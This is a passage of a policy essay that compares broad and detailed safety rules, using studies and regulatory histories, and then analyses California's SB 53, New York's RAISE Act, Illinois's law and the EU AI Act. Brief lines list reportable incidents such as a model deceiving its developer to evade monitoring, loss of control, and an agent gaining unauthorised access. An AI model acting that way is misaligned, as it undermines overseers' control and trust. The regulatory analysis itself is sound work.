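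Specific rules lost this advantage when they did not explicitly cover the tempting act. They then had no effect on decisions, while the effect of general rules depended less on the type of act. To take a hypothetical example, a ban on accepting gifts from suppliers might stop an employee from taking a watch but not a free holiday disguised as a conference. A general rule to "avoid conflicts of interest" would probably be less effective against taking the watch but might have some effect on whether the employee takes the holiday.

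People who received both a general and a specific rule behaved no better than those who received only one. Mulder and colleagues suggest that people may interpret the general rule in light of the specific one. Similarly, if a statute adds a list of required tests to a duty of care, developers may come to treat the list as the whole duty, even if the statute states that it isn't.

*Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* reports experiments with 3,226 American online workers, who could earn more money by breaking a rule. Compliance fell substantially when it was unclear whether the rule applied, and also when participants saw someone else bend or break it. Seeing someone obey the rule did not increase compliance. Ambiguity and seeing a violation together reduced compliance about as much as either did alone, which suggests that many people obey a rule only until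 they find one excuse not to. Follow-up experiments found that ambiguity also weakened the shared belief that bending the rule was wrong.

### Experiments in which general rules worked better

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) found the opposite in two experiments with chief financial officers, described in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*. The officers were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flatters the company, when the accounting standard was less precise. (Accountants call any official accounting requirement a "standard", however precise it is.)

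Precise rules can help a company that wants to report aggressively. For example, American accounting rules once treated a lease that lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life roughly like a purchase, which added debt to the company's books. A company could keep the debt off its books by signing a lease for 74% of that life. This would have been much harder to defend if the only test had been whether the lease was in substance a purchase.

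The officers also agreed with one another more under the less precise standard, which doesn't fit the usual view of vague laws. Diver had suggested measuring a rule's transparency by how often a sample of people agree when they apply it. By that measure, the vaguer standard was more transparent. Trained professionals may share a good sense of honest accounting, while some exploit a precise threshold and others don't. Frontier AI has no comparable tradition yet, so its developers would probably agree less on how to apply a vague standard.

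### What might explain the conflict

The effect of a specific rule may depend partly on whether it covers the tempting act. Mulder and colleagues found that specific rules influenced decisions only about the acts they covered. The accounting result fits a version of this explanation, since a 75% threshold does not rule out a lease at 74%.

People also need a reason to exploit vague wording. In *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) found that rules and general standards affected compliance similarly when participants knew nothing about how others behaved. The wording mattered once participants had that information, and learning that others disobeyed had a much greater effect than learning that they complied. A second study found a similar relationship between legal ambiguity and self-interest. This could explain why ambiguity did so much harm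 in the experiments with online workers, who could make money by breaking the rule.

Another possible explanation is that financial officers know auditors, regulators and courts may later examine their accounts, and under a vague standard they can't defend themselves by pointing to a threshold. Sennetti, Becker and Lawrence (2011), in *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*, found that jurors judged auditors more harshly when the auditors had relied on a principles-based standard. Hindsight bias influenced these judgements, but whether the client's loss was moderate or severe did not.

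The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts. A strong committee made officers less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one. So if the prospect of review explains why officers behaved better under the less precise standard, they were probably worried about reviewers outside the company. An experiment that varied both the wording and the chance of outside review would be a much better test.

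If outside review is what makes vague wording effective, a duty of care for AI developers needs a regulator or court that will examine their decisions. Without one, developers would be more like the online workers, who had an unclear rule and money to gain. But the finding about jurors suggests that a developer that took sensible precautions might still lose in court after an accident that looks predictable in retrospect.

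### From individuals to companies in a race

These experiments studied individuals, most of whom had little or nothing at stake. Even the financial officers made only hypothetical decisions. A frontier developer has lawyers, investors and competitors, and may have billions of dollars at stake in a release. Some of the effects could well be larger for companies. A legal department can search systematically for acts that a specific rule doesn't cover, while a participant in an experiment has to notice them unaided. Developers also watch one another closely, so one company visibly bending a rule might do more harm than the good done by several that comply.

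Other effects could be weaker in companies. Mulder and colleagues explained their results by the excuses individuals make to themselves, but a company's decision often involves many people, some of whom have a professional duty to object. Companies can also ask a regulator what a vague requirement means before they act, which participants in these experiments generally could not do.

The experiments also vary how precise a rule is much more than how much it demands. They can help a legislator choose between "take reasonable care" and a list of tests, but they provide little evidence on whether a developer that must publish a safety plan will also test its models properly. To study that, researchers could have teams compete to build a model bridge, with a prize for the first to finish. Some teams would only have to write a safety plan, while others would also have to pass a load test, with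 equally clear instructions for both. The researchers could then count how many bridges collapsed and how many of the teams that only had to write a plan tested their bridge anyway.

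## The record of other regulated industries

Governments have moved between detailed rules and broad duties in several industries. The results come from real companies with money at stake, and they show what happens when a law leaves companies and inspectors to work out the details. They don't test minimal specification directly, because most of the broad duties demand a great deal in a few words.

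### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared nursing-home inspections in two countries and found that inspectors applied vague rules more consistently than precise ones, the opposite of what most people would expect.

Australia had mostly regulated nursing homes' physical conditions and health-care inputs, which an inspector could check with a ruler, a thermometer or a doctor's signature. In 1987, after a series of scandals, it adopted 31 broad standards about residents' lives, including requirements that staff respect residents' dignity and that the environment be homelike. US regulators, by contrast, had kept splitting broad standards into narrower ones, because nursing homes complained that vague standards led to unfair ratings and consumer groups complained that nobody could enforce them. By 1986 there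 were more than 500 federal standards, and with state rules added, most inspectors had over a thousand to check.

To measure consistency in Australia, the researchers placed an experienced nurse in each of 50 homes at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit. Each then rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. Their total scores for each home had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, their ratings matched in 88% of homes.

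American studies found much less agreement. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart, and only 8% of the 437 deficiencies they cited were on both teams' lists. In Tennessee, where the visits were a day apart, the second team cited only 25% of the regulations that the first cited. Agreement was highest, at 58%, in a study in which both teams visited at the same time.

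These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the American studies counted only deficiencies, while the Australian one also counted agreement that a home had met a standard. Suppose two teams check the same 500 standards and each cites 20 violations, 5 of which both cite. They agree on 470 of the 500 ratings, or 94%, but on only 5 of the 35 violations that either team cited, or 14%.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer this by reporting that Australian inspectors found plenty of problems, with fewer than half of homes meeting 12 of the 31 standards, and agreed about failures as often as about passes. In the United States, two-person teams in Wisconsin had an average reliability of 0.78 when they rated homes on just 11 criteria, although their ratings had almost no relationship to the number of violations that official inspectors cited.

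The researchers watched 103 inspections to find out why. An Australian team could go through all 31 standards together and list the good and bad evidence on each. It then had to explain every rating to the home's managers, so it usually noticed when it had no evidence for one. American teams had hundreds of standards, too many to do this. They looked for problems, searched for regulations that fitted them, and ticked "met" for everything else. One team passed a home on every dietary standard because the home's dietary problems were too serious to investigate in the time available. A dietician visited two weeks later and failed the home on many of those standards.

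More rules also gave inspectors more discretion. They could cite the same fault under a regulation that made it a repeat violation or under one with no real consequences. Detailed procedures were also easier to exploit, as the multitask model predicts. If inspectors counted the residents at activities, managers could have staff wheel in sleeping residents.

Sometimes a rule defeated its own purpose. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the regulations forbade. Neither of them could use the toilet, and moving either would have caused distress. He ignored the violation but warned the managers that another inspector might not. Under a standard about residents' welfare, both inspectors would probably have reached the same conclusion.

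Consistent ratings can still be wrong. American inspectors checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem Australian inspectors consistently missed. Australian teams asked how a home managed residents' money but didn't audit the accounts, so two teams could easily agree and both overlook a fraud. Braithwaite and Braithwaite admitted that their samples were small and that their hypothesis might be false. They also suspected that inspectors in different Australian states disagreed more. Training also contributed to the consistency of ratings under the short list, since 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards.

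This is a reason to keep the list of AI developers' duties short enough that an inspector can investigate each one. It is a much weaker reason to leave out a technical test, because the American check on medicines found dangers that a general conversation about care missed.

### General duties in British workplaces

Before 1974, British safety law consisted largely of detailed rules for particular processes. Esbester notes that the rules quickly became outdated as technology changed, that there were too few inspectors, and that about five million people had no protection. A committee under Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, concluded in 1972 that there was too much law and that employers and workers should take more responsibility for safety.

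Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, which makes it harder to escape conviction by arguing that the duty is vague. The act also led to a single regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose inspectors can order dangerous work to stop. Britain kept detailed regulations for many hazards alongside the general duty.

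Spence (2022), HSE's former chief statistician, calculated in *What difference did Robens make?* that the rate of fatal injuries fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8% a year. But the rate had already been falling by about 3.5% a year in the 1960s. If that trend had continued for 45 years, the rate would still have fallen by about 80%.

The table shows the average annual change in injury rates in Britain and other large economies. The periods range from 25 to 46 years, depending on the data available.

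| Country | Fatal injuries | Non-fatal injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | −4.8% | −4.0% |
| Germany | −7.2% | −4.4% |
| Poland | −4.7% | No comparable data |
| Canada | −4.6% | No comparable data |
| Spain | −4.5% | −2.0% |
| France | −4.4% | −2.4% |
| Japan | −4.2% | No comparable data |
| United States | −1.1% | −3.0% |

Deaths fell about as fast in most of the other countries as in Britain. Spence assumed that none of those countries had a system like Britain's but did not examine their laws. The evidence on non-fatal injuries is more favourable to the British system. Britain improved faster than most, and its rate had been rising slightly in the 1960s. However, the consistent figures start only in 1986/87, twelve years after the act.

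People also moved from mines and factories into safer jobs. Researchers at the University of Warwick found that this explained about 60% of the fall in non-fatal injuries between 1986 and 2003. Other countries' economies changed in similar ways, so Spence still concluded that the reforms deserved part of the credit, especially for non-fatal injuries. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't separate the effect of the general duty from the effects of the new regulator and the wider coverage. The fatal injury rate also stopped falling around 2010, while the act was still in force, so other influences matter.

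The record on illness is worse. The rate of work-related stress, depression or anxiety rose 131% between 1990 and 2019/20, though people may also have become more willing to report it. Spence thought the data were too limited to judge the act's effect on health. In *Work and Health*, Brodie (2025) reviewed a book that describes the period since Robens as fifty years of regulatory failure, and praised its account of the system's "stark deficiencies". The general duty's best record is on injuries, which are much easier to count and to trace to a particular workplace than most illnesses.

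### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Spence's figures are a poor guide to catastrophes, which are too rare to show up in a trend. Britain's offshore oil industry is a better comparison for AI in this respect. Until the late 1980s, the Department of Energy regulated it with detailed rules. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp argue in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that these rules encouraged operators to comply without assessing the dangers of their own platforms.

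On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and requiring a safety case for each installation. A safety case is a document in which the operator must identify how a major accident could happen, argue that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and show that its managers can keep the installation safe.

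A safety case is a management-based duty that also requires the operator to get the regulator's acceptance. From the end of November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation in British waters without that acceptance. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by March 1995 assessors had raised 13 problems that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 more that might have prevented it. Operators responded with changes such as new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes.

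HSE also examined 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures to compare risks before and after the planned improvements. Based on the estimates in those safety cases, expected deaths would fall from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%, if operators finished the work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

The regulations were only one of the causes. Nine of the 21 companies in a survey said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Some of the work would probably have happened after such a terrible accident whatever the law required. Complying with the regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

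Later studies could count oil and gas leaks, which are far more common than fires and can cause them. Wired-Gov's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2* (2003) gives 241 reported leaks for that year, and Offshore Technology gives 73 for 2016. But production had also fallen, and the reporting system had changed. There is also no good baseline from before the disaster, since the dataset described in HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* begins in October 1992.

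Acheampong and colleagues adjusted for the number of installations and for their type, age, location and water depth, and found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40% in all. But the trend was no longer statistically significant once they also adjusted for the price of oil. Oil prices rose over much of that period, so their effect is difficult to separate from the passage of time. The researchers attribute the decline to the commitment of operators and the regulator, but without a comparison group they can't show that safety cases caused it.

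The danger remained even though there were fewer leaks. In 2018, HSE warned operators that the industry had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years, according to the trade magazine JPT.

### New Zealand's leaking homes

In 1991 New Zealand replaced detailed building standards with a code that specified how a building had to perform. Builders could follow an approved method or propose an "alternative solution" supported by tests or expert advice. Private certifiers could compete with local councils to approve plans and inspect the work. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the government hoped these changes would make builders more innovative and efficient.

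From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses without eaves became popular in New Zealand, which is much wetter than the Mediterranean. Builders fixed a continuous outer layer of plaster or fibre cement over a timber frame, often without a gap for water to drain through. Wind drove rain into cracks in this layer, and the trapped water rotted the timber, which from 1995 was often untreated.

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem. Its central estimate was 42,000 homes, with a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion for repairs and related expenses, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

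Layton warns against treating the NZ$11.3 billion as the cost of the new law. Adjusting for rising building costs reduces it to NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices. Discounting later costs would reduce it further, to about NZ$2.1 billion if owners paid an average of 20 years after the act and the discount rate were 5%. A full evaluation would also exclude repairs that would have been needed under the old rules and count any savings from innovation. Layton thought it just conceivable that the reform had done more good than harm, but the savings would have to be large to outweigh the damage to so many houses.

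The code's wording left room for bad designs, but someone still had to approve them. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes these approvals to weak feedback between the local authorities that applied the code and the people who could have revised it, and to unclear responsibility for spotting failures. A house can take years to rot, so an inspector could approve many more like it before anyone noticed the damage.

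The parties were also confused about who had to comply. A 2009 government review found that many designers thought the builder was responsible for meeting the code, while builders thought the council was. Lawsuits came too late to correct this. Many builders had gone out of business by the time owners sued, so councils often had to pay other people's share of the damages. The government later offered to pay a quarter of eligible owners' repair costs, which Layton feared would encourage people to take more risks.

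New Zealand replaced the regime in 2004 with one that was more conservative but still performance-based, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. Councils needed accreditation to approve buildings, and when Layton wrote, 69 councils were accredited but no private certifiers were. But a few detailed rules might have prevented much of the harm. Builders already knew how to treat timber and leave a drainage gap, and an inspector could have checked both before the walls went up.

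### Grenfell Tower and the guidance below the law

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in panels with a core of polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic. The Building Regulations already contained a broad requirement that external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire". The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's first report (2019) found that the tower's walls had failed to meet it and had actively helped the fire to spread.

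Much of the trouble came from the official guidance on how to comply, which accepted a Class 0 rating for the outer surface of a wall. This rating was based on small-scale tests of the surface, so a panel with a thin aluminium skin could achieve it even though its core burned fiercely. The inquiry's final report (2024) describes a large-scale government test in 2001 in which panels of this kind burned violently. The responsible department neither published the results nor tightened the guidance.

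The inquiry also found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed how badly one version performed in fire tests. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, put fire-resistant boards in a test wall and left them out of its description of the test. The council's building inspectors failed to examine the design properly. As in New Zealand, the people who chose the materials each thought someone else was responsible for the materials' safety.

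A more precise law would have helped with some of this. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new blocks of flats more than 18 metres high. Designers can understand that rule without interpreting the word "adequately", and inspectors can check it from a product's fire classification. But both still depend on the manufacturer to test the product honestly, so independent testing is a safeguard for the precise rule as well as the broad one.

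The inquiry found that builders and designers often treated the guidance as if it were the law. It recommended a clear warning that following the guidance would not necessarily satisfy the law. AI developers could likewise mistake a published list of tests for the whole of a broad safety duty. Mulder and colleagues' experiments also suggested this risk.

May (*Regulatory regimes and accountability*, 2007) found gaps in accountability where regulators of buildings, food and nuclear power plants had moved from prescribing actions to regulating systems or results. May concluded that such gaps can make regulation less effective and allow companies to gain subtle influence over their regulators.

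### Principles-based supervision of British banks

Britain's Financial Services Authority had detailed rules as well as eleven broad principles, one of which required firms to maintain "adequate financial resources". In 2007 it announced that it would rely more on the principles and less on the rules. That September, customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that had relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. The government nationalised Northern Rock in 2008 and later put £45.5 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland, which was also failing.

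The FSA's 2008 internal audit of its supervision of Northern Rock found serious failures. In 2006 the agency had extended the time between full reviews of the bank from 24 months to 36 and had not required it to run a risk-reduction programme. A principle requiring adequate resources could do little to protect the bank when supervisors seldom asked how it would survive if its lenders withdrew.

Detailed rules failed too. International rules on bank capital filled hundreds of pages, and in June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock to use its own models to apply them. The bank expected to need less capital as a result and announced a higher dividend a few weeks before the run. Its immediate problem was a shortage of cash, which those rules barely covered.

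Hector Sants, chief executive of Britain's Financial Services Authority, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The agency hired more supervisors and began to question banks' business models as well as their internal procedures. Its fines rose from about £5 million in 2007 to more than £300 million in 2012, mostly for manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The rise in fines doesn't show that banks became safer. Banks also had to hold more capital after the 2008 financial crisis, so nobody can isolate the effect of closer supervision.

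International comparisons don't settle the matter either. American regulators relied more on detailed rules, and many American banks failed. Canada's bank regulator also described its approach as principles-based, and no Canadian bank failed in the crisis, but it combined its principles with a firm limit on how much banks could borrow relative to their capital. Britain's current conduct regulator kept the eleven principles as broad duties and in 2023 added a twelfth, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

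### Plans that companies write for themselves

The best evidence on management-based duties comes from studies with a comparison group. During the 1990s, fourteen American states adopted laws requiring factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Massachusetts, for instance, required a written plan but did not force factories to carry it out. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) compared changes at about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. Reported toxic releases fell by roughly 30% more where the laws applied, but the effect faded after about six years.

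That is a large effect for a duty that requires so little. Managers may have discovered cheap ways to use fewer chemicals when they first had to study their factories. This would also explain why the effect faded, since later reviews would find fewer easy savings. An AI developer writing its first safety plan might likewise find some cheap improvements. But it would have less reason to adopt a safeguard that delayed a profitable release, because preventing a catastrophe saves it no money in an ordinary year.

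The release figures were also companies' own estimates, and factories only had to report a chemical if they used more than a certain amount. Bennear later estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts might reflect factories falling below that threshold. Some may have used only slightly less of a chemical and then disappeared from the data.

California offers evidence on how inspectors should enforce a planning duty. Since 1991 it has required employers to have a written injury prevention programme, look for hazards, investigate accidents and train staff. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Mendeloff and colleagues (2012) evaluated this requirement. When inspectors cited an employer for failing to do specific things, such as training staff or investigating accidents, injuries fell by more than 20% over the next two years. There was no clear improvement when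 they cited an employer only for having no written programme. Most citations were of this kind, and the average fine was about $150.

These employers weren't a random sample, and inspectors may have focused on workplaces with unusually high injury rates, which would probably have fallen anyway. A stronger study, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), compared 409 workplaces that California had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. So inspections can improve safety, and the RAND study suggests that they work better when inspectors look beyond the paperwork.

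### Which of these advantages frontier AI has

Broad duties worked better when skilled inspectors could question the company, someone could measure the results, and inspectors came back. The nurses who worked as inspectors in Australia had all three advantages. Offshore assessors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive had specialist knowledge and could refuse permission to operate. Northern Rock's supervisors had similar authority but didn't use it, and New Zealand's inspectors approved houses before anyone could see the results.

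Some people have the skills to inspect frontier AI, but many of them work for developers or for evaluators that depend on developers for access. Governments could hire more, and because there are few developers, a small team could get to know each one well. That familiarity would also make it easier for inspectors to become too friendly with the companies, the risk May identified. SB 53's safety framework resembles a safety case, but a developer doesn't need the state to accept it before releasing a model.

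Inspectors could visit AI developers often, but test results would soon lose their value because a developer may replace its main model several times in a year, whereas a nursing home changes little in that time. Repeated visits would be more useful for checking things that last longer, such as how the company investigates incidents and who can stop a release.

Measurement is the biggest difficulty. Testers can measure whether a model answers questions about pathogens, but not how much its answers change the chance of an attack. Nursing-home residents could say whether they liked the food, but the people a misused model would harm have probably never used it and can't report that its safeguards are getting worse.

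A regulator also cannot tell whether a law works just by waiting to see if catastrophes become rarer. Suppose an industry has a disaster every 20 years on average. It has about a 22% chance of going 30 years without one, and a law that halved the risk would raise that chance to 47%. Thirty years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the law worked. By contrast, a regulator would notice within a year if 241 leaks a year fell by half, because chance alone would usually change the total by only about 15 in either direction.

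Reforms also tend to follow disasters, when companies are frightened and would probably become more careful anyway. Legislators usually change several things at once, as Britain did in 1974 and again after Piper Alpha. With only a handful of industries to compare, nobody can separate the effect of a law's wording from the effect of the people who enforce it. These records are much better evidence of how a law can fail than of how much safer a particular AI law would make anyone.

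AI regulators could collect data on small incidents, as HSE does with leaks, but they would need to choose the right ones. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven people, company executives were on board to celebrate seven years without a serious injury to a worker. That record covered injuries from accidents such as slips and falls, which had little to do with the pressure in the well. For AI, a count of rude or inaccurate answers would probably be just as misleading. Regulators would learn more from incidents that could have been the first steps of a catastrophe, such as an intruder getting past one layer of security around the model weights, or an AI agent gaining access its developer had not given it.

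## What the enacted frontier AI laws require

Four enacted laws set safety duties for frontier developers, but as of December 2026 only California's and the EU's apply. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

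New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and it takes effect in stages during 2027 and 2028.

### The four laws compared

The three state laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as using "the same core regulatory template", and AEI also groups them. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU column also covers the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with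 the AI Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| **Safety framework** | Required | Required | Required from 2028 | Required by the code |
| **Prescribed content** | Ten headings | Ten headings, covered "in detail" | Ten headings | Four short duties in the act; ten detailed commitments in the code |
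| **Incident reports** | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code |
| **Outside audit** | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No audit, but the code usually requires outside testing |
| **Limit on releasing a dangerous model** | Only what the developer's framework promises | Same | Same | The code forbids release if the risk is unacceptable; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
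| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

EU and California penalties differ most for the biggest companies. The EU could fine a developer with annual turnover of $10 billion $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

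Smaller developers have duties under the state laws but face little threat of a penalty. A company that has trained a model above the threshold and earns less than $500 million must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. However, the main penalties in all three statutes apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up that had not yet sold anything could hide an accident and owe nothing under these provisions. It might be liable under other laws.

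The fixed computing threshold also leaves some models out. A new model trained with just under 10^26 operations is exempt from the state duties even if it is more capable than an older one above the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns, however, that a broad definition would burden relatively benign models. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold as posing systemic risk.

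The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. The states use the same four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

- Someone gains access to model weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

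A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights under the first category if nobody had yet been hurt. State regulators will therefore receive few of the near-miss reports that have been useful in the offshore oil industry, unless developers submit them voluntarily. The EU code, by contrast, expects developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

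### How a published promise becomes a legal duty

All three state laws rely on the same device, which makes a developer's own safety framework binding. Under SB 53, it works like this:

1. A large developer writes a framework that describes its approach to each of the ten headings, such as how it identifies dangerous capabilities and how it decides whether to release a model.
2. It publishes the framework on its website.
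3. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
4. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
5. If it fails to follow the framework, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

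The enacted laws fix several weaknesses of voluntary frameworks. Developers that had never published a framework must now do so. Breaking a safety promise is a violation even if nobody gets hurt, so developers can no longer treat their promises as publicity. A developer that deletes a promise has to publish and justify the change. Critics can also compare developers more easily when all of them write under the same headings.

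Developers still choose what they promise. The California legislature acknowledged this minimal specification in its findings, about as explicitly as a statute is likely to. The findings state that the act aims at more transparency but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The act requires disclosure but contains no general duty to take such care, so this protection depends on what developers choose to do.

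### A weak framework that the developer follows exactly

Suppose that Alder, a hypothetical large developer, wants to comply with SB 53 as cheaply as possible. The table shows part of its framework.

| Heading | Alder's framework | What Alder can do without breaking its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | "A model is dangerous if it can carry out a biological attack without human help." | Treat a model that coaches a novice through every step as safe |
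| Safeguards | "We apply the safeguards that management considers appropriate." | Rely on one filter that users can easily evade |
| Outside assessment | "We consult third parties when we think it useful." | Consult nobody |
| Security of weights | "We require passwords and annual staff training." | Leave the weights unencrypted |
| Decision to release | "The head of product reviews the test results." | Release the model whatever the results are |

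Alder tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The head of product reads the results, and Alder publishes an accurate summary of them and puts the model on sale the same day. Alder has followed its framework exactly, so the attorney general has no violation to penalise.

Publication still does some good, since it lets anyone see that the model failed to reach Alder's threshold only because the threshold was absurdly high. Customers might leave, journalists might investigate and legislators might act, but none of these reactions is certain, and the model is already available. Alder could also learn less by testing less. SB 53 requires it to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, so if its framework commits it to very few assessments, it will have very little to send.

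California's statute sets a minimum slightly above zero, since it defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A court could decide that a page announcing that the company does nothing is not a framework, because it contains no protocols. Alder avoids this problem because it has protocols, though poor ones. New York's version might be somewhat harder to satisfy, since it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Nobody can know how much difference these words make until a court or regulator interprets them.

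Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks can also punish the more careful of two companies. Suppose Birch, a competitor of Alder, promises four weeks of testing by two outside evaluators before every release, but stops after three weeks because a rival is about to launch. Birch faces a penalty for breaking its framework, while Alder, which tested for two days, faces none. A cautious lawyer would advise Birch to replace "four weeks" with "an appropriate period".

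Birch might be able to release the model without breaking its promise. It could change the framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change with a justification four weeks later. The statute doesn't specify whether a new version takes effect on adoption or on publication. The attorney general could argue that the old version binds the company until the new one is published. That seems the better reading of a law about public commitments, but Birch could cite the 30-day period for publishing changes in its defense.

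The fine is also small compared with the cost of delay. If the extra week would cost Birch $20 million in sales, Birch would save money by skipping it and paying the $1 million maximum. A court could impose more if it found several violations, but the act doesn't define how to count them. Lawsuits may be a stronger deterrent. All three state laws leave other legal remedies intact, so people harmed by Birch's model could sue for negligence and use the broken promise as evidence. People harmed by Alder's model would have less evidence, although a court could still find Alder's testing unreasonable.

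### New York's lost limit and Illinois's audit

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That ban would probably have applied to Alder. Governor Hochul negotiated the March 2026 amendment with lawmakers, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's law, which has no such ban.

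The amended act prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact people, so a developer that files it can still release a dangerous model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois copied this requirement.

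New York's more important addition is a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules adding new reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably require Alder to explain its threshold in more detail, but the law doesn't clearly allow it to require a better threshold.

Illinois went further on checking compliance, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must cover compliance, any material deviations and the strength of the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

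The audit checks compliance, so it would help with Birch much more than with Alder. An auditor would discover the missing week in Birch's test records. But the auditor would also find that Alder had done everything it promised, and might have to give it a clean report, perhaps with some critical remarks about its controls. The audit is a securing protection, in the earlier argument's terms, for a developer's duty to follow its own framework. In California, where there is no such audit, that duty depends mostly on employees who report violations.

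Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient. State officials also appear to have a right only to the redacted report, so they may not be able to tell if the developer has redacted too much.

### How the EU code fills in a short duty

The EU AI Act imposes more demanding duties. Article 53 requires nearly all developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately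 secure.

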